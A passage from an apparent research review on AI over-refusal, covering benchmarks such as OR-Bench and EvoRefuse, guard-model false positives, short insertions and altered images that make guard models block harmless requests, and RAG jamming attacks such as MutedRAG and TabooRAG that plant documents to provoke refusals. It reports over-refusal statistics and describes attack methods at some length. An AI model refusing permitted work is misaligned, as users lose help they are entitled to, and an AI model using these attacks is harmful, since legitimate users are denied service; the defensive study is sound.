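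Fallback also creates a security risk. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's evaluations of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. If so, a false positive can leave a user with a model that is both less capable and easier to attack, and an attacker might benefit from triggering the fallback first. This last point is an inference from the test results, not a documented attack.

Anthropic kept the same arrangement for its next release, on 9 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the two models as identical except that Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos through its recently expanded verification programmes. This gives a pharmaceutical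 company a way to avoid the stricter filters, but probably doesn't help a schoolteacher with a worksheet on flu vaccines.

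## Models that rewrite prompts to measure over-refusal

To measure how often assistants refuse harmless requests, researchers need a large set of requests that they know to be harmless but that an assistant might refuse. User complaints don't show this rate, and a random sample of ordinary requests would contain too few refusals to be useful. Since 2024, several groups have used language models to write such requests in bulk. This method is the closest controlled analogue of the teacher's rewriting step.

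The first test for over-refusal, *XSTest* (2023), contains 250 hand-written safe questions that superficially resemble harmful ones, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. It attributes the false refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that a model is too sensitive to certain safety-related words and phrases. Within a year, Llama 3 70B could answer nearly all the questions, so researchers needed a harder test.

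### How OR-Bench works

In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of test prompts for over-refusal. They first used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with fewer safety restrictions, to write about 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as violence, privacy and hate. They chose Mixtral because models like GPT-4 are trained not to write such requests.

Mixtral then rewrote each harmful request as five harmless ones that other models would probably refuse. Its early attempts were poor because it tended to move the crime into a film, or to add reassuring words such as "legal" without changing the rest. The researchers told it to avoid both and showed it five good rewrites to imitate.

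Some rewrites were still harmful, so a panel of three models (GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) voted on each one, and those that a majority labeled safe went into the benchmark. When the panel rejected a rewrite, a small model without safety moderation answered it, and the rewrite still went in if the panel labeled the answer safe.

Cui and colleagues produced 80,000 prompts this way. They made a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models had refused, and collected 600 harmful prompts to catch assistants that answer everything. They tested 32 assistants.

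These scores are now out of date. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set and 99.8% of the hard subset. GPT-4o refused 6.7% of the hard subset, and Llama 3.1 70B refused 3.0%. The hard subset exaggerates over-refusal because the researchers chose prompts that models like the ones they were testing had already refused.

The assistants that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals on the hard subset fell from 57.4% in an early 2023 version to 12.7% in a 2024 version, but the later version refused only 62% of the harmful prompts.

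In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) ran 21 open models on OR-Bench and three other tests. They found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless prompts and producing harmful content. If Cui and colleagues' pattern held for these models, the correlation should have been clearly negative.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Al Hasan and Biswas counted a reply as harmful only if its content was unsafe, so a model could respond to a harmful prompt with something innocuous and still do well. Several of the models they tested also produced almost no harmful content, which left too little variation to show much of a correlation. Still, some of the individual scores suggest that the trade-off is avoidable. On OR-Bench, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and produced harmful content for 0.16% of toxic ones. Airavata, an Indian model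 of the same size, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and produced harmful content for 11.7% of the toxic ones. The 2024 correlation probably reflects how companies were training their models at the time, rather than a trade-off that every safe model has to make.

### Searching for prompts that models refuse

OR-Bench's rewriting model received no feedback on which of its rewrites an assistant had refused. Two other methods use a model's reactions to guide the writing. Both need a surrogate model, which is an accessible model for testing text before using it on other models.

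An, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models*, had open models compose prompts from scratch, one token at a time. At each step, the method looks for the token that most increases

log P(prompt | context) + β · log P(refusal | prompt).

The first term is higher for prompts that sound like something a user would write, and the second for prompts that the surrogate is likely to refuse. If the weight β is too small, the surrogate answers the prompts, and if it is too large, many of the prompts are harmful. A middle range works because models tend to refuse harmless prompts less confidently than harmful ones. In XSTest, Llama 2's refusal probability alone separated harmless prompts from harmful ones with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing.

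The resulting set, PHTest, has 3,260 prompts from three small surrogate models. Some of the prompts transfer, meaning they have the same effect on models they weren't tested on. Claude 3 Opus refused 21% of the clearly harmless prompts. Many prompts in two of PHTest's categories contain no harmful words, so lexical overfitting can't fully explain false refusals.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EVOREFUSE*, rewrote existing prompts over many rounds. In each round, GPT-4o produces variants of a prompt by adding misleading context, sensitive words or extreme emotion. It has to justify why each variant is harmless, and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, throws out those it considers unsafe. The surrogate, Llama 3.1 8B, answers the remaining variants several times, and each variant *x* gets a score:

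*F*(*x*) = average over replies of [log P(the reply is a refusal) + λ · (mean log-probability of the reply's tokens)].

The score is highest for prompts that Llama refuses with confidence, and λ sets the weight given to confidence. GPT-4o then combines parts of the best variants into new ones. The best candidate of the round replaces the current prompt if it scores higher, and otherwise replaces it with probability exp((*F*(new) − *F*(current)) / τ), where τ shrinks over the rounds. Accepting some lower-scoring prompts early on keeps the search from settling on the first decent prompt it finds.

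The method produced a test set of 582 prompts, which nine models refused 35% of the time on average. Wu and colleagues also applied the earlier methods to requests from the same source, and the average refusal rate was 14% with OR-Bench's method and 19% with An and colleagues'. Most of the refusals on the evolved prompts therefore seem to come from the search rather than from the topics of the requests. Claude 3.5, which played no part in the search, refused 74% of the evolved prompts, more than the surrogate's 65%. Mistral 7B refused only 12%, so transfer depends heavily on the model.

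One of their experiments is quite close to the teacher's case because it began with harmless prompts, taken from XSTest. After five rounds of rewriting, Llama 3.1 8B, which had instructions to refuse unsafe requests, refused a high proportion of them. A model can evidently rewrite harmless text into harmless text that another model refuses, at least when it is told to provoke refusals. The teacher's rewriting model had no refusal score to improve, so the 14% refusal rate after a single pass is more relevant, though that pass also used a model told to provoke refusals.

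### Results for current models

The most useful recent figures come from Jordan (2026), *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, which tested whether a model that has just refused a large request becomes more willing to grant a smaller one. To find suitable requests, Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets once to each of six models in August 2026. Two models from other companies judged every reply, and a reply counted as a refusal only if both agreed.

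The table gives results for four of the six models, as percentages of prompts. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) describes FalseReject as a collection of 16,000 model-written requests that only seem toxic, with a human-annotated test set. PHTest appears twice because An and colleagues labelled some of its prompts controversial.

| Prompt set | Opus 5, blocked by classifier | Opus 5, refused | GPT-5.6 Sol, refused | Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused | Haiku 4.5, refused |
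|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 17.4 | 6.2 | 9.9 | 19.3 | 32.8 |
| PHTest, harmless | 3.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| PHTest, controversial | 12.4 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 8.4 | 20.1 |
| FalseReject | 13.0 | 15.7 | 26.3 | 27.1 | 45.2 |
| EvoRefuse | 10.1 | 2.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 11.9 |

XSTest no longer distinguishes between these models, since 0.4% of its 250 prompts is one prompt. The evolved prompts also trigger far fewer refusals than they once did, probably because they were built against models that are now two years old. Every model still refuses many of the FalseReject prompts.

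The first column matters most because Jordan used the codes returned by the API to separate classifier blocks from the model's own refusals. On OR-Bench's hard subset, the classifier accounts for 73.7% of Opus 5's apparent over-refusals, and retraining the model wouldn't fix those. Other models had far fewer blocks over the whole collection: 146 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 38 and 19 for the two Gemini models, and none for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5.

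A deployed safety classifier blocked about one in six supposedly harmless prompts that a different company's model had rewritten. This is close to the pattern in the teacher's case, but OR-Bench lacks a control. Its original prompts were harmful, so comparing them with the rewrites can't show whether rewriting makes a harmless text more likely to be blocked.

The same classifier blocked 16.3% of the prompts in StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. Opus 5 itself refused another 80.8%, so the classifier probably covers only a few subjects and leaves the rest to the model. That makes StrongREJECT a poor test of whether the classifier can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. PHTest, where people assigned the labels, allows a fairer comparison. The classifier blocked its controversial prompts almost four times as often as its harmless ones, so it was responding at least partly to something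 that people also found doubtful.

Jordan also ran a rewriting experiment in the opposite direction. It used 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, that models had refused on some attempts and answered on others. Jordan rewrote each as a request for an explanation of the same topic. The models then answered 263 of the 265 on every attempt, compared with about 29 expected by chance alone. The kind of output requested can evidently matter much more than the topic. The experiment provides little evidence about classifiers, though one of the two exceptions was a block.

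### Are the prompts really harmless?

If a prompt labeled harmless is in fact harmful, the benchmark counts a correct refusal as a mistake. Cui and colleagues compared their panel of models with human experts. The panel was almost as accurate overall (93.0% versus 94.0%), but it accepted twice as many harmful prompts (16.0% versus 8.0%). It accepted 96.0% of safe prompts, and the experts accepted 94.7%.

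Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of the rewrites were harmful before the check, about 1.8% would be harmful after it, and they estimate that the true starting figure is below 10%. Even an error of 1.8% matters, because assistants refuse harmful prompts far more often than harmless ones, so the mislabelled prompts make up a larger share of the refusals than of all the prompts. The earlier formula for the share of correct blocks applies here too, with mislabelled prompts in place of harmful conversations.

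Suppose that 1.8% of the prompts labelled harmless are actually harmful, and that assistants refuse 90% of those. For an assistant that refuses 10% of the truly harmless prompts, about 14% of the refusals counted as mistakes are correct. For one that refuses only 2%, the share is about 45%. The benchmark score is therefore less meaningful for assistants that refuse fewer harmless prompts.

Harmful prompts are especially likely to end up in the hard subset, because Cui and colleagues selected it for refusals. If 1.8% of the 80,000 prompts were harmful, there would be 1,440 of them, more than the 1,319 hard-subset prompts that Jordan used. A low error rate in the full set therefore doesn't guarantee a low one in the commonly used hard subset, although this comparison is a worst case rather than an estimate. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used 962 manually filtered OR-Bench prompts,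 presumably because some of the others were doubtful.

The choice of panel also affects the scores. Cui and colleagues tried Claude 3 Opus as a judge but dropped it because it was too conservative and agreed less with the other judges. Claude models then got some of the worst over-refusal scores. Some of their refusals were surely mistakes, but part of the gap between Claude and other models may just reflect the disagreement that kept Claude off the panel. Gemini 1.5 Pro was on the panel and still refused 88.0% of the hard subset, so a model's verdict on a prompt can be very different from how it responds to that prompt. The second-chance rule is also weak, because a small model's harmless answer may only show that the model didn't know anything dangerous.

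Human labels help, but people disagree as well. Wu and colleagues asked three people who work on language technology to rate the prompts in several test sets:

| Test set | Safe | Debatable | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| OR-Bench | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| EvoRefuse | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| PHTest | 86% | 8% | 6% |

These figures are averages, and individual raters for OR-Bench differed from the average by as much as seven points. The new raters considered 6% of the PHTest prompts unsafe, which is odd because An and colleagues had labelled every prompt by hand and removed the harmful ones. On XSTest, current models refuse about as many prompts as the raters found unsafe or debatable, so the last few refusals may not be mistakes.

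An and colleagues classed 1,191 of their prompts as controversial instead of forcing a yes-or-no label on them. For these prompts, either the rules don't settle the matter or there is a real chance that the user means harm. Refusing a controversial prompt may therefore be company policy, whereas refusing a clearly harmless one is a mistake. Claude 2.1 refused 70% of the harmless prompts and 87% of the controversial ones, while Claude 3 Opus refused 21% and 47%. Most of the improvement was on the harmless prompts.

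*AOR-Bench* (2026), a test with spoken requests, draws the opposite conclusion from human disagreement. Its three annotators all gave the same answer to a question about harmlessness in 84% of 50 cases, and the paper concludes that a panel of models is more reliable. A panel is certainly more consistent, but models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, and their agreement can't reveal that. An audit in *OVERT* (2025), which covers image generators, found a fairly low rate of errors in the other direction. Of 200 prompts that a model had labelled unsafe, people judged 4.5% to be safe.

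In some fields, researchers can label prompts without relying on the judgement of models or annotators. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) used templates to write 141 requests about protein design, in groups of three that differ mainly in the target. They based the labels on public databases and official lists. Requests are benign if the target is a human protein with no biosecurity flag, and "dual-use" if it is a toxin or a protein from a pathogen on the US government's list of dangerous agents. Across 19 models, refusal rates on the same prompts ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

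Weidener and colleagues rank the models by their refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus their refusal rate on benign ones, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. Grok 4.20 came first with 0.787, though it ranked seventh by overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions of Opus and was no better at catching dual-use requests. The method only works in fields with official lists of dangerous things, and no such list exists for hate speech or deception.

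### One prompt or a whole conversation

Nearly all these tests send one short prompt in a new chat and count the assistant's written refusals. The teacher pasted in three pages, and a classifier stopped the conversation. A written refusal deprives the user of one answer, but a block can persist for the rest of the chat, and over-refusal rates don't measure that loss. They also can't be converted into block rates. The first two columns for Opus 5 show that the model refused more FalseReject prompts than the classifier blocked, while on EvoRefuse the classifier blocked over four times as many as the model refused.

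Refusals are easy to miscount. Wu and colleagues identified them by their opening phrases. When Jordan tried this on the 2026 models, GPT-5 mini's refusal rate came out at 32.8%, compared with 20.9% according to the judges, because that model often opens with a phrase typical of refusals and then answers. For Opus 5, the rate was 7.0% by opening phrases and 11.5% according to the judges. One of the study's authors labelled 100 replies by hand and agreed with the judges on 91% of those where the judges agreed with each other. Most of the judges' errors there were answers they had mistaken for refusals.

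*GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well a language model can simulate an environment, such as a game or a piece of software, over many turns. It wasn't designed to provoke refusals, but Claude Fable 5 refused 80% of the items and Opus 5 refused 64%. The newer Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 each refused about 41%. The stated reason for over 99% of the refusals was a restriction on cybersecurity content. Fable 5.1 refused 374 of 526 items about code but only 11 of 334 about games.

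Opus 5 refused 40.7% of the items that reached back 40 turns or fewer and 72.6% of those that reached back further. Fable 5.1 refused 40.9% of both groups. Longer conversations may have been more likely to trigger the older filters, although the long items could also have contained more code. *GlobeBench* has no harmlessness labels, so it can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate. But its items are ordinary simulation tasks, and Opus 5 refused only 24% of OR-Bench's hard subset, which Cui and colleagues built from refused prompts.

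## Short insertions that make guard models block harmless requests

OR-Bench and EvoRefuse consist of whole requests that a model wrote to sound suspicious, but a much smaller change can also trigger a block. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) added a few words to ordinary questions about mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 then flagged nearly all of them. They first released the study in October 2024, so the models they tested are now old.

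The attacker's goal is denial of service, making a service unusable for its legitimate users. Many programs that connect to a language model wrap each question in a prompt template, a stored text with standing instructions. An attacker might change the template through a flaw in the software, or persuade the user to install a "better" one. The program then adds the attacker's text to everything the user sends. The user sees an ordinary question followed by a rejection. Starting a new chat doesn't help, because the program uses the same template.

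Zhang and colleagues tried this attack on AnythingLLM, a tool for building applications on language models, and Llama Guard 3 blocked almost every request. A public database listed 46 vulnerabilities in the tool, most of which gave attackers improper access to files. An attacker with that access could do plenty of other damage, so this attack would mainly suit someone who wants the disruption to look like the AI company's fault.

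### What counts as success

Let *f* be the guard model, which returns 1 for text it flags and 0 for text it passes. The attacker wants

*f*(*u* + *t*) = 0 and *f*(*u* + *t*′) = 1 for every *u* in *M*,

where *M* is a set of harmless user prompts, *t* is the original template and *t*′ is the template with the insertion. The first condition provides the control that most complaints about Fable 5 lack.

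An automated search finds the insertion. It rewards text that is short, makes the guard model block harmless requests, and doesn't resemble known harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues ran the search 20 times for each setting and measured success on prompts the search had not used.

They call the insertions "seemingly safe", but some are broken English containing a word for a violent crime. A person reading the template would probably notice the word, and a guard model arguably should react to it. A stricter version of the search therefore excluded a list of toxic words. Llama Guard 3 still blocked 97.6% of requests, though the insertions grew from about 30 characters to 49. On the first Llama Guard, the same restriction cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 81%.

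### How often it worked

Llama Guard 3 blocked 97.4% of requests when the attack added about 30 characters, using only English words, to the end of each request. The table gives success rates for searches with no vocabulary restriction. Some of these searches used the target model's weights, while others could only send it text and observe the result. Vicuna is an open assistant trained on ChatGPT conversations.

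| Target | Search used the weights | Text at the end | Text at the start | Text at a random point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Yes | 96.3% | 68.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Yes | 97.2% | 92.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Yes | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | Yes | 99.9% | 99.8% | 94.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | No | 85.1% | 86.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 52.7% | 28.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | No | 15.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |

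Random placement lowered the success rate on every target. An attacker who controls a template can choose a fixed position, but a rewriting model puts its words wherever they fit, so the last column is closer to the teacher's situation. The attack also worked better on short prompts. The tested prompts ranged from about 100 to 3,000 characters, and the teacher's three pages are probably longer than any of them. A stray phrase in a long worksheet should therefore have less effect than these figures suggest, unless it is much more alarming than the text around it.

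Without access to the model's weights, the search found shorter insertions for Llama Guard 3, averaging 12 characters, or about one or two words. Llama Guard 3 still blocked 85% of harmless requests when these insertions were placed at the end.

The Llama Guard models became easier to attack with each version. Zhang and colleagues tried seven settings with access to the weights, and their average success rate rose from 76% on the first version to 90% on the second and 93% on the third. They conclude that developers had paid too little attention to deliberately triggered false positives.

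Llama Guard 3 blocks few harmless requests in normal use. In *Safety Reconstructed*, it flagged 5.2% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, which An and colleagues designed to provoke refusals. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that a Llama Guard model rejected 1.8% of harmless prompts (33 of 1,805). A low false-positive rate on ordinary text evidently gives little protection against text optimised to cause a block.

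### Why a few words can be enough

Guard models can react strongly to a single word on its own. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave six guard models a user message containing only a blank space, then replaced the space with the word guard models use to label harmful text. The first Llama Guard's estimated probability that the message was safe fell from 76% to 18%. For Llama Guard 3 it fell from 91% to 53%, and for WildGuard, another open guard model, only from 99.5% to 92%.

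A single word isn't a request, so a guard model shouldn't classify it as a harmful one. But this word is also one of the answers the guard model can give, and its presence in the message may make the model more likely to output it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an answer placed in the message can influence guard models than that they react this way to every alarming word.

*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) used a wider range of words. It looked for words that are common in prompt-injection attacks but rare in ordinary requests, then had GPT-4o-mini write 339 harmless sentences around them, which a model and human reviewers checked. Four open prompt-injection detectors each wrongly flagged more than 40% of the sentences. Llama Guard 3 did well on them but missed many real attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* later used the same sentences for its own test of suspicious words.

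In this test, one company's model wrote harmless text and other developers' classifiers flagged it. This closely resembles the teacher's case, except that Li and Liu told the model which words to use and didn't test the same sentences without those words.

Li and Liu tested their own detector on every word and word fragment in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word or fragment can't be an attack, so each one it flagged revealed a bias. They then retrained the detector with 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged words and fragments. The new detector averaged over 83% accuracy across ordinary text, attacks and harmless sentences with suspicious words. At least some of this sensitivity therefore comes from gaps in the training data, which developers can fill.

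The effect of a suspicious word can depend on the subject of the text. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested assistants trained to resist prompt injection. An assistant trained with one method refused about 70% of harmless samples containing words such as "ignore" or "override", whatever the subject. An assistant trained with another method refused 3% to 7% of such samples in general, but 45% to 65% when the text was about computer security. These are refusals by assistants rather than blocks by guard models, but they suggest that a rewriting model could do more harm by adding a suspicious word to a technical text than to a recipe.

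*Safety Reconstructed* tracked guard models' scores while revealing XSTest's prompts from left to right, a tenth at a time. The scores of several guard models jumped from low to nearly certain when a suspicious fragment appeared. The rest of the sentence might explain the fragment, but it may do little to lower a score that is already so high.

Such high confidence also makes the threshold less useful, because raising it doesn't remove false positives that score close to 1. Liu and colleagues found that most verdicts from the first Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard came with at least 90% confidence. When IBM's Granite wrongly flagged harmless prompts with suspicious words, its average confidence was lower, between 61% and 71%, so a higher threshold might remove some of those errors.

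An insertion in the request could also affect the check on the assistant's reply. In another experiment, *Safety Reconstructed* paired each of 250 safe replies with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. Guard models were supposed to judge only the reply. With the unsafe prompt, the share of replies flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and 21 points for Llama Guard 3. It did not rise for ShieldGemma, which has separate instructions for judging prompts and replies. The experiment used prompts that really were unsafe, so a similar effect from an insertion in a harmless prompt is an inference.

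### Transfer to other models

Zhang and colleagues developed the insertions on Llama Guard 3, then tested them on four other models without further search. The insertions worked on 65.8% of requests to Llama Guard 2, 54.8% to Vicuna, 27.8% to the first Llama Guard and 0.7% to GPT-4o.

Their explanation is that text transfers best between models with similar architectures or training data. Meta built Llama Guard 2 and 3 on Llama 3 models, and the first Llama Guard on Llama 2. A search aimed at the first version reached 96.3% with the text in the same position, so that version isn't especially hard to trigger but responds to different text.

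Vicuna fits this pattern less well. It also descends from Llama 2, but the insertions worked on it twice as often as on the first Llama Guard. Zhang and colleagues consider Vicuna generally weak against adversarial text, which may be the reason. Four targets are too few to separate the effect of shared training from the weakness of a particular model.

Insertions that an attacker develops against an open guard model are likely to work on closely related models but may not work on others. Services that run a public guard model or a lightly modified version of one are therefore the most exposed. A company that trains its own classifier on its own data may be safer, but the study didn't test the separate classifiers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use. Meaningful text might also transfer between different assistants if they refuse requests on similar grounds.

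### Does reasoning protect GPT-4o?

GPT-4o refused at most 15.5% of requests in the attack without access to model weights, and Gemini's rate was similarly low. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that these are reasoning models, whose step-by-step thinking is less affected by meaningless insertions, but they didn't test this.

GPT-4o isn't usually classed as a reasoning model. *RSafe* (2025), a paper on guard models that reason, gives OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples of models with a built-in reasoning process. GPT-4o can reason in writing when prompted, but it doesn't routinely produce a hidden chain of thought before answering.

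A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o had a different task. A guard model has to decide whether a message contains anything unsafe, and a few strange words may be enough for it to flag the message, while an assistant can ignore them and answer the question. General ability probably matters too, because Vicuna is also an assistant and the transferred insertions stopped it more than half the time. Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o all lack a built-in reasoning process, and the more capable models resisted better. This comparison is rough because Zhang and colleagues didn't run every version of the attack on all three.

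They give the same explanation for an attack that changes the model itself. They retrained GPT-3.5 on 20 examples that taught it to refuse requests containing a polite, ordinary instruction. It then refused 77.8% of harmless requests containing that instruction, while GPT-4o refused 12.5% after the same retraining. Resistance to retraining could depend on many things besides reasoning, including how OpenAI carries out the retraining.

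Later work gives little support to the idea that reasoning protects guard models. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) had a guard model write out its reasoning five times for each input. The verdict on text changed in only 2.5% of cases, which the paper takes as a sign that the answer was fixed before the reasoning began. But good reasoning would also reach the same answer every time, so stable verdicts alone don't prove this.

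*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) makes the more theoretical argument that a guard model's reasoning can't contain any information about the correct verdict that the input lacks, because the model produces that reasoning from the input. That is true, but reasoning can still help a model use the information it has, just as most people need to write out a long multiplication to solve it. The paper's experiments are more persuasive. Classifiers that were trained with standard methods and answered in a single step did at least as well as the reasoning guard model.

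Written reasoning also seems to make little difference on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The guard model in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), which writes out a case for each verdict, wrongly flagged 4.8% of XSTest's safe prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) replaced the written reasoning with internal computation and got 4.0%, a difference of two prompts. Neither figure measures resistance to a deliberate attack.

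### The defences that Zhang and colleagues tested

Two defences designed against jailbreaks reduced the attack's success rate, to around 40% in the better cases. One makes random changes to the text to try to break a carefully tuned insertion. The other adds a second optimised text meant to counteract the insertion.

They also cut the share of harmful requests that the guard models caught to below 30% and raised the share of ordinary harmless requests that they flagged to above 10%. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, as in the earlier invented example, a guard model with those rates would catch fewer than 30 of the 100 harmful conversations in a million and block about 100,000 harmless ones. The defence would subject everyone to false positives, even though the attack affects only people whose templates somebody has altered.

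Zhang and colleagues also recommend ordinary protection against phishing and software flaws. When many requests fail, they recommend manually checking what the program sends. This check does not reduce the guard model's accuracy, and a user who looks at the full request, including the template, has a good chance of spotting 30 characters of gibberish.

### Newer guard models

Nobody appears to have repeated the text experiment on guard models released since Llama Guard 3. In *EchoGram*, HiddenLayer security researchers Schulz and Yeung (2025) also produced harmless prompts that an open prompt-injection detector flagged. They warned that large numbers of these false alarms could make real attacks harder to find.

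In the closest successor, *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered everyday photographs so that guard models would flag any request that included them. They describe the changes as imperceptible. In their scenario, the attacker posts the pictures online and waits for other people to use them. With access to the models' weights, they succeeded 76% to 86% of the time on four guard models, tested with user questions not used to create the attack. They could also choose which violation the guard model reported. When they aimed for a sex-related crime, about 80% of the altered photographs made Llama Guard 3 Vision report one, which could have worse consequences for a user's account than a block alone.

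One of the four guard models, ShieldVLM, reasons before it decides. The attack had its lowest success rate against ShieldVLM, 75.6%, but the next lowest was 79.2%, so reasoning offered at most a small advantage. Compressing or blurring the pictures helped only somewhat, reducing the success rate on Llama Guard 3 Vision from 78.4% to between 61.4% and 71.2%.

An altered image made for one guard model worked on another only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. Shi and colleagues attribute the low rates to the different components the models use to process images. They point out that low transfer would suit a company attacking a competitor, because the attacker's own guard model would be unaffected.

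*0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) objects that the experiment hides how often guard models flag unaltered pictures. Shi and colleagues removed images that Llama Guard 3 Vision already classified as unsafe, and replaced questions that triggered a block on a clean image. This is a sensible way to show that the alterations caused the blocks, and it matches the first condition in Zhang and colleagues' definition. But because of this filtering, the false-positive rate of at most 0.4% on clean images doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use.

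Newer guard models do flag harmless text by mistake. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8% of PHTest's harmless prompts, slightly more than Llama Guard 3. The largest Qwen3Guard flagged 19.8% on its strict setting, and a small Granite model flagged 72%. *PGuard* (2026) tested everyday harmless queries, which aren't meant to provoke a guard model. The variants of its guard model flagged 3.7% to 5.1% of them on average, and both versions of Qwen3Guard flagged more.

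A guard model can do well on one test and badly on another. The largest ShieldGemma flagged only 2% of PHTest's harmless prompts, but *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guard models, found that the ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 blocked large amounts of safe content. None of these tests predicts how a newer guard model would respond to a search like the one Zhang and colleagues ran.

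## Documents written by one model that make others refuse

An assistant can also refuse a harmless question because of a document the user never sees. Many retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which look up documents for the model to read along with the question, search material that outsiders can write or edit, such as wikis, forums and customer reviews. Since 2024, researchers have shown that adding a single document to the searched material can stop an assistant from answering a question it would otherwise have answered.

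In TabooRAG, the most recent of these attacks, one language model writes a document that makes models from several other companies refuse harmless requests. It is the best evidence so far that this can happen across companies, but it measures the assistants' own refusals, not blocks by separate safety classifiers.

### How one document blocks an answer

A RAG system turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with the user's question. A retriever then picks the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's, often the top five, and the model answers from those. A planted document has to reach the top five and then change what the model does, so

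chance of a blocked answer = P(retrieved) × P(refusal | retrieved).

An attacker can get a document retrieved fairly easily by copying the expected question into it. Causing a refusal is harder, because the attacker doesn't control the other four retrieved documents, which often contain the answer.

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) called this kind of attack jamming in *Machine Against the RAG*. A restaurant owner might use it to keep bad reviews out of an assistant's summaries. Users have little reason to suspect sabotage, because assistants often decline to answer and a refusal contains nothing to fact-check.

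The planted document is the question followed by 50 tokens chosen by an automated search. The attacker first picks a refusal to aim for, such as a statement that answering might encourage harm. At each step, the search tries 32 replacements for one token. It places each version in the library in turn, sends the question to the target system, and keeps the version whose reply is closest in meaning to the chosen refusal.

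Shafran and colleagues counted a success only if the system answered the question without the planted document and failed to answer with it. They tested six small open models, and the attack succeeded on 28% to 73% of questions, depending on the model, the question set, the retriever and the chosen refusal. Documents made for one of these models worked less often on others, at most 19% of the time on another of the six and at most 13% on larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

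In 2024, the researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo write the documents in ordinary English. When instructed to make another model refuse on safety grounds, it succeeded on only 1% to 33% of questions. Sometimes GPT-4 Turbo refused to write the document. Replacing it with Claude 3 Opus halved the success rate on average, and in the published examples Claude wrote a normal description of the subject instead.

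Rewriting can also remove a trigger. When GPT-4 Turbo paraphrased the documents from the automated search, their success rate fell below 10% in every case. This is unsurprising, because the documents were mostly gibberish, which paraphrasing turns into normal text.

### MutedRAG

Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, used a cruder method called MutedRAG. They planted openly harmful requests from a public test set, each with an instruction that directs the model's attention to it. The model correctly refuses the planted request, which the user never made, and the user gets that refusal instead of an answer.

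On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, this caused eight models to leave 65% to 97% of the questions unanswered, depending on the model. GPT-4 failed to answer 79% of them, but only about 25% on two other question sets. One planted request can also block answers to many questions. With access to the retriever's internals, Suo and colleagues grouped 4,232 HotpotQA questions into 785 clusters and wrote one document for each cluster. GPT-3.5 then failed to answer 92% of the questions.

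The attack mostly fails on newer models. In the TabooRAG study, it worked on fewer than 6% of questions in every set when repeated on GPT-5.2.

### How TabooRAG works

In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the harmful request with a plausible reason not to answer. A TabooRAG document presents the subject of a harmless question as restricted, supposedly because discussing it would endanger people, promote prejudice or break a legal rule. The document contains no instruction to refuse. If a model treats the document as true and declines to answer, it is following its safety training based on false information.

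The attack has four roles:

| Role | Model in the main experiments | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | GPT-5.2 | Writes and revises the document |
| Surrogate | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Answers the question with the document among its sources |
| Judge | GPT-5.2 | Decides whether the surrogate refused |
| Unknown target | Nine models, one at a time | Receives the finished document |

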